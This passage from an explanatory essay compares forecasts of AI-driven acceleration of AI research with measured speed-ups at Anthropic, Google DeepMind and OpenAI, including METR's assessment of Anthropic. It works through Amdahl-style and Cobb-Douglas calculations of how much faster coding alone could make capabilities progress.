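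With Lifland's central values, the expected date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimated effect of AI on research before the coder arrives, including the correction for diminishing returns. Modelling experiment compute added roughly another year, slower growth in companies' compute and staff added one more, and other changes to the model's inputs added the last. These changes concern how soon the coder arrives rather than how useful it is, but the forecasters also expect further improvements in coding to matter less and less as experiment compute becomes the bottleneck.

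METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies Amdahl's law more strictly. If AI automates a fraction f of research work and does it much faster than people, labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. If AI automated only coding, f would stop at coding's share of the work. The AI Futures model allows AI to automate all coding at some level of capability, but in METR's model f approaches 100% of research work without ever reaching it. Going from 98% to 99% automation would raise 1/(1 − f) from 50 to 100, so the largest gains come from automating the last few tasks. The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and it assumes strict Amdahl conditions without testing them.

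### Forethought's estimate for full automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider AI that can do all AI research, not only the coding. They estimate that replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, the same scenario as in Forethought's interviews, would make progress in AI software between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

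They reached this range by comparing several methods:

| Method | Speedup of software progress |
|---|---|
| Interviewees' direct guesses about overall progress, doubled because software accounts for about half of it | 10 |
| Interviewees' separate guesses about each source of speedup, doubled in the same way | 28 |
| Researchers' guesses about working with less compute | 21 |
| A Cobb-Douglas formula for labour and compute | 15 |

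Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be conservative. They also suspected that weaker AI systems would have found the easiest improvements before full automation arrived.

Their formula shows how much of the gain depends on work other than coding. It raises the speed of researchers to the power of 0.5, and their number to the power of 0.3 because they partly duplicate each other's work. Having 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast, would therefore make software progress 15 times as fast (5.5 × 2.8). If AI instead made only coding instantaneous, and coding took up half of researchers' time, they would work twice as fast and software progress would be 1.41 times as fast. Even with σ at 1 and coding 100 times as fast, software progress would be only 3.2 times as fast.

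Davidson and Houlden nevertheless think their fully automated system is probably closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to its superhuman AI researcher. Their system is only as good as the average employee, while the superhuman AI researcher matches the best one. The superhuman coder can also do more than code. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central expectation is that its research judgement will match that of a researcher at the 25th percentile of the company, although their estimated speedup of 5 leaves out this help. A company with such a system could automate some of its decisions as well as its coding, so forecasts of what happens after the coder arrives depend partly on how good AI judgement will be.

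When AI does all the research, better software provides more research labour, which improves the software further. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before, where β again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find and λα measures how much the extra labour speeds up research. Their central values imply a β of about 0.25 and a λα of 0.3, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, at least until software approaches its limits. If AI could only code, and the work left to people limited how much labour was useful, better software would no longer add useful labour. The λα term would disappear, and each doubling would take about 19% longer than the last.

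### Comparing the forecasts with events

The figure of 5 is still untested, because no AI system clearly meets the definition of a superhuman coder. But forecasters also predicted how much AI would speed up research before that point, and the dates for some of those predictions have arrived.

AI 2027's website put the research speedup at 1.13 in April 2025 and 1.3 in December 2025. The forecasters have since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. By mid-2026 they judged that overall AI progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted, depending on how they combined the measures.

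By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought in November 2026 that METR's estimate of a roughly 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic meant reality was several months ahead of AI 2027. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The two judgements don't directly conflict, because the forecasters' review came earlier and covered many kinds of prediction, while METR's figure concerns capabilities progress at one company, which also depends on training compute.

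Greenblatt had expected a smaller speedup, forecasting only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The bottom of that range matches the estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had already revised his forecast of progress in 2026 from a little slower than in 2025 to considerably faster, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research. On software tasks with easily checked results, AI could handle work about 20 times as long as on METR's standard tasks, while he had expected it to be about 4 times as long.

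If coding takes half of researchers' time and Amdahl's law holds strictly, the top of Greenblatt's range is close to the most that automating coding alone could achieve under his formulas. Instantaneous coding would then make research 1.46 times as fast, which would make capabilities progress 1.31 times as fast. An acceleration of 1.9 would require something else as well, such as AI help with other research work, code that replaces some of that work, or faster growth in compute.

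## Measured speed-ups at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Researchers have measured AI's effect on individual programmers and on whole companies. The formulas linking coding speed, researcher uplift, research speedup and capabilities progress let us predict the others from a measurement of one. We can use them to ask whether faster coding alone could have produced the progress that companies now report.

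### Individual developers and researchers

METR ran the best-known experiment on individuals in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been about 20%.

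The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the developers mostly used models that predate the current generation of coding agents. The gap between how fast they thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is still relevant, because many later figures for AI companies come from asking staff how much faster they work.

METR started a larger trial later in 2025 but abandoned its design early in 2026. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Others took part but withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no effect, although AI would cut the total time for all ten by a quarter. Developers had also begun to run several agents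 at once, so METR could no longer tell how long each task took.

In the data METR collected, developers from the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger because some tasks were missing from the data.

A survey avoids this problem because nobody has to give up AI. METR's May 2026 survey asked people separately about the speed and the value of their work, but that doesn't correct for people misjudging their own speed.

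Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about its models. In its February risk report, the company used the results to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the results and concluded that they provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR cited its earlier finding that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. It agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests.

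By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The figure could mean at least three different things:

| What "12 times faster" might mean | Researcher uplift | Capabilities progress |
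|---|---|---|
| Coding is 12 times faster, and used to take half of researchers' time | 1.8 | 1.27 |
| This week's work would have taken 12 times as long without AI | Between 1.9 and 12 | Between 1.3 and 2.9 |
| AI is as useful as doing everything 12 times faster | 12 | 2.9 |

The right-hand column uses Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 and assumes that better methods account for two thirds of capabilities progress. In the middle row, for example, a researcher still spends half the week coding, but at 23 times the old speed. That week's work would take 12 weeks without AI. It is worth 12 times as much only if all the extra code is as useful as the old code. If the researcher needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the uplift would be just 1.9.

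The poll's respondents may have meant any of these. Many probably thought of the tasks they now give to agents, which would make the figure closer to a coding speedup or METR's uplift on new tasks than to researcher uplift.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring a whole company's progress avoids some of these difficulties, because faster work counts only if it leads to better models. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

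According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, including scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety.

METR took no payment apart from free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

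METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the evidence that would show how the speed-up works. METR itself found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

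The published part is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
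| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. But as Brinsa points out, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark questions varies. Changing those assumptions gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

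METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first is correct, 1.9 is probably too high, but the second gives less reason to lower it.

Mowshowitz notes that newer unreleased models also raised the estimate, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. He adds that they make it harder to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed as before, which someone could conclude from the public models alone. The distinction matters because one good idea or one unusually large training run can produce a jump, while a steeper trend requires something that keeps producing improvements.

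Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up research considerably but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

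Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is reached when overall capabilities progress is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, if AI could plausibly be the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

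### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If this means 80% of the increase above the old pace, AI raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one, and other causes brought it to 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and one researcher thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

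One rival explanation is a change in training methods. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a series of posts by a pseudonymous writer that continued into late 2026, points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in a very similar way about a year earlier. Their scores on the public version of the index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Nobody attributed that earlier acceleration to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused it.

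Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but did in late 2025. If coding agents had caused the later change, nostalgebraist argues, one might expect progress in the industry's most advanced models to have sped up twice, to four times the original pace. Instead, each company's progress sped up once. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year, but that does not by itself show that AI assistance is responsible, because a new training method could also change the trend for a long time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives some support to this idea. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed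 to reasoning models.

This explanation is compatible with METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025. The disagreement is about October 2026, by which time METR believes AI had become the main cause, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. Later results could help separate the two explanations, because a gain from adopting a new training method should eventually stop growing, whereas gains from AI assistance should increase as the assistants improve.

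### Tadepalli's argument about research compute

Tadepalli accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive but thinks METR gives it too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but not an increase in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If researchers can suddenly produce many more ideas and programs, a company has good reason to buy more chips to test them.

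His calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, under which the extra progress from one more chip is proportional to (labour/compute)^0.55. Suppose the company buys chips until the next one costs as much as its contribution is worth. If AI makes labour K times as productive, and both the price of chips and the value of progress stay the same, the company restores that balance by using K times as much compute. Research then speeds up by

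K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI's direct effect accounts for 55% of the increase and the extra compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, splits that 80% in the same proportions. This gives 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with the remaining 20% due to everything else.

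Tadepalli acknowledges that the assumption about price is the weak point. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and serving customers, and each extra chip may cost it more than the last. AI would deserve 80% of the credit it shares with compute only if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5 times whenever research compute doubled. Tadepalli thinks AI's share would be lower still if labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than Greenblatt's formula assumes.

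A company may also need time to shift chips to research. AI would get 80% of the shared credit if Anthropic had made only about a third of the adjustment that Tadepalli considers optimal. He finds such a slow response implausible, because AI companies pay close attention to how they allocate compute. But a partial adjustment is much more plausible than he suggests when the uplift is large. If AI made researchers ten times as productive, the optimal response would be ten times as much research compute, on top of its usual growth. A third of that adjustment, on a logarithmic scale, would still be slightly more than a doubling. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute already grows fourfold a year, so a further tenfold increase within a year seems infeasible.

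Barlark also reports Tadepalli's charitable reading of METR's figure. METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra research compute, reasoning that the company could use it well only because it had AI. On that reading, the two estimates don't conflict, since the first measures how much faster progress is because AI exists and the second measures how much faster it would be if the company had AI but no extra chips. Only the second holds compute fixed, as the cap on faster coding does.

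METR's interviews are consistent with coding having become so fast that other constraints now hold back at least some researchers. One told METR that colleagues now try many more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because the coding alone took a day or two. Another described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR nevertheless foresaw no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the following twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can afford to keep adding chips, not that chips don't matter.

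### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to additional compute and organisational investment.

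The finding is less surprising given that Google DeepMind also reported that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If this human involvement meant that AI only doubled the speed of coding, and researchers used to spend half their time coding, their uplift would be 1.33. Research would go 1.17 times as fast and capabilities would progress 1.11 times as fast. A change of 11% could easily go undetected in an index based on a handful of models a year.

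In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. AI's contribution may have grown since the October report. AI could also be helping a great deal without raising the pace above its old trend. If improvements get harder to find, a company needs ever more research effort to keep progressing steadily, and AI may be providing the effort that used to come from new staff and chips.

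OpenAI's published figures mostly measure its researchers' output, not how quickly its models improve. After July 2026, the researchers' use of coding agents rose about tenfold and they changed far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. If code leads to better models through experiments, most of the extra code had little effect on that step, so the amount of code changed is a poor measure of progress.

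The capability index gives a similar picture, at least for public models. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's scores have followed a roughly straight line since their slope changed in 2024, with no apparent second change when its staff began to use agents heavily. But OpenAI has stronger models that it has not released, and at Anthropic, internal models made the acceleration easier to see.

The three companies' speed-ups have not been measured in the same way. Anthropic's figure comes from outside evaluators who used the company's own version of an index, Google DeepMind's comes from its own staff, and OpenAI's production figures measure something else. Even if all three companies got the same benefit from AI, their figures could differ because of different earlier trends, or because they adopted important training methods at different times or bought chips at different rates.

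### From doubled progress back to researcher uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much more productive AI must have made Anthropic's researchers if it doubled the company's capabilities progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Capabilities progress comes from better methods and from growth in training compute. Compute growth did not speed up, so for total progress to double, methods must have improved more than twice as fast. They would have to improve 2.5 times as fast if they normally account for two thirds of progress, or three times as fast if they account for half. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because both the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

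Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better methods. Cotra assumes labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so research speed rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to become four to nine times as productive to make research two to three times as fast with the same compute.

The last step accounts for the fact that improvements get harder to find. Faster research uses up the easier ones sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

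Suppose a company's research effort used to grow by 50% a year, just enough to offset the increasing difficulty and keep progress steady. If AI doubles the speed of research, each year adds as much difficulty as two years did before. To maintain that pace, effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, in a year, but the usual growth in staff and compute still supplies only 1.5. AI has to supply the other factor of 1.5, so its multiplier on research effort must rise from 2 to 3 during the year. Under the square-root rule, researcher uplift must then rise from 4 to 9.

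After several months of faster progress, Cotra therefore suggests an uplift of about 10 today, though much more or much less is plausible.

Greenblatt's formula implies an uplift of only 5.3 for a doubling of progress. This is lower than Cotra's figure mostly because the formula applies at the moment progress doubles, while Cotra's figure applies after progress has stayed doubled for some time.

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 agrees surprisingly well with the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. This is weak support, because nobody knows whether the people who voted with emoji meant the same thing by their votes. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. With the first two steps alone, doubling the pace of progress requires an uplift of 6 to 9. If AI made progress only 1.32 times as fast, which is 80% of the gain in the lower estimate of 1.4, the same steps give an uplift of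 2.2 to 2.7.

If research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding clearly could not produce a tenfold uplift, because researchers would need to have spent at least 90% of their time coding before AI. If code can substitute for other work as in the Cobb-Douglas case, and coding took half their time, a tenfold uplift would require coding to be 100 times faster, which is what Kokotajlo and Lifland guess for a superhuman coder.

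### What faster coding alone predicts

The same calculation also works in reverse, starting from an assumption about coding. The table below gives the maximum speed-up from instantaneous coding under Greenblatt's formula. With a coding share of one half, capabilities would progress at most 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, depending on whether better methods account for half or two thirds of that progress.

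| Coding share before AI | Highest researcher uplift | Highest research speedup | Highest capabilities progress (methods two thirds) | Highest capabilities progress (methods half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.94 | 1.63 | 1.47 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.42 | 1.95 | 1.71 |

All these figures describe the moment when coding becomes instantaneous. Coding cannot get any faster after that, so it cannot provide the growing uplift that Cotra's last step requires. If effort used to grow by 50% a year, as assumed above, a research speedup of 1.46 would shrink to 1.27 after a year, and capabilities progress would fall from 1.31 to 1.18 times the old pace.

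Comparing these predictions with METR's findings means choosing which acceleration to explain and how much of it to attribute to AI. The next table works backwards from several combinations of these choices. The calculations assume strict Amdahl conditions, use Greenblatt's labour exponent, attribute two thirds of progress to methods, and ignore the increasing difficulty of research.

| Measured acceleration | AI's part in it | Capabilities progress with AI's part alone | Researcher uplift needed | Coding share needed |
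|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | All | 1.90 | 4.7 | 79% |
| 1.9 | 80% (METR) | 1.72 | 3.8 | 74% |
| 1.9 | 44% (Tadepalli) | 1.40 | 2.3 | 57% |
| 1.4 | 80% (METR) | 1.32 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 1.4 | 44% (Tadepalli) | 1.18 | 1.5 | 35% |

If coding took half of researchers' time, automating it would not be enough to explain METR's central figures. AI would have to make progress 1.72 times as fast, but automating coding alone could make it at most 1.31 times as fast. The lower estimate of 1.4 is almost exactly at that limit, even if 80% of the speed-up is due to AI. Tadepalli's division of the credit also brings the higher estimate fairly close to the limit.

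METR's data therefore count against the cap but don't rule it out. Reaching the cap would also require coding to be practically instantaneous, and no company has described anything like that. If coding were ten times faster, uplift would be 1.82 and capabilities would progress at most 1.26 times as fast.

### What could account for progress above the cap

Coding may have taken up more of researchers' time than the usual estimate of half. A share of 74% would be enough to produce METR's central figures if coding were now instantaneous. That share is near the top of the plausible range, where "coding" includes looking after training runs and shared infrastructure, so agents would have to make that work instantaneous too. If they made all coding in this broad sense only ten times faster, a 74% share would give an uplift of 3, and capabilities would progress at 1.55 times the old pace.

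Researchers may also have replaced other work with code, as in the case of the researcher who described people trying ideas they once skipped. In the Cobb-Douglas case, with a coding share of 50%, coding has to become only 14 times faster for an uplift of 3.8. If code is a poorer substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, coding would have to become well over a thousand times faster for the same uplift. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents is 2.5, based on the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. That uplift would make capabilities progress 1.44 times as fast, which is above the strict cap but well short of 1.72.

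The most obvious explanation is that AI speeds up more than coding. If coding took half of researchers' time and is now ten times faster, an uplift of 3.8 requires everything else to go 2.3 times as fast. Anthropic's automated reviewer already checks every change to its code, and Claude diagnoses broken experiments. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was told of "signs of life" in more autonomous work on model training, though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of that work without people. These reports make some speed-up outside coding very likely, but none of them documents a change nearly as large as doubling the speed of choosing and interpreting experiments.

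Additional experiment compute could produce the same result even if AI helped only with coding. If instantaneous coding gave an uplift of 2, and Anthropic also had 2.9 times as much experiment compute as its old growth rate would have provided, research would go 2.35 times as fast and capabilities would progress at 1.9 times the old pace. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's research compute grew by that much more than usual, because METR publicly ruled out only faster growth in training compute.

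None of these explanations has to be sufficient on its own. If we start from Kwa's uplift of 2.5 and assume that other research work also goes 1.3 times as fast and that experiment compute is 1.5 times its old trend, the uplift rises to about 2.85. Research then goes 2.1 times as fast, and capabilities progress at 1.76 times the old pace. Three fairly modest departures from the coding-only case would be enough to match the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

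The index may also exaggerate the change. AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks with checkable answers, which companies can most easily train models to do. Anthropic's best models now answer most of the questions correctly on many of the index's benchmarks, so the estimated pace depends increasingly on a few hard questions and on assumptions about how hard they are. A slow period for Anthropic before October 2025 would also make the later trend look steeper. METR was uncertain how far gains on the index carry over to less clearly defined work. It said that a speed-up of only 1.3 times would not surprise it even for well-specified tasks. If progress on less clearly defined work sped up by that much, and AI caused 80% of the increase, coding at its cap could account for all of AI's part.
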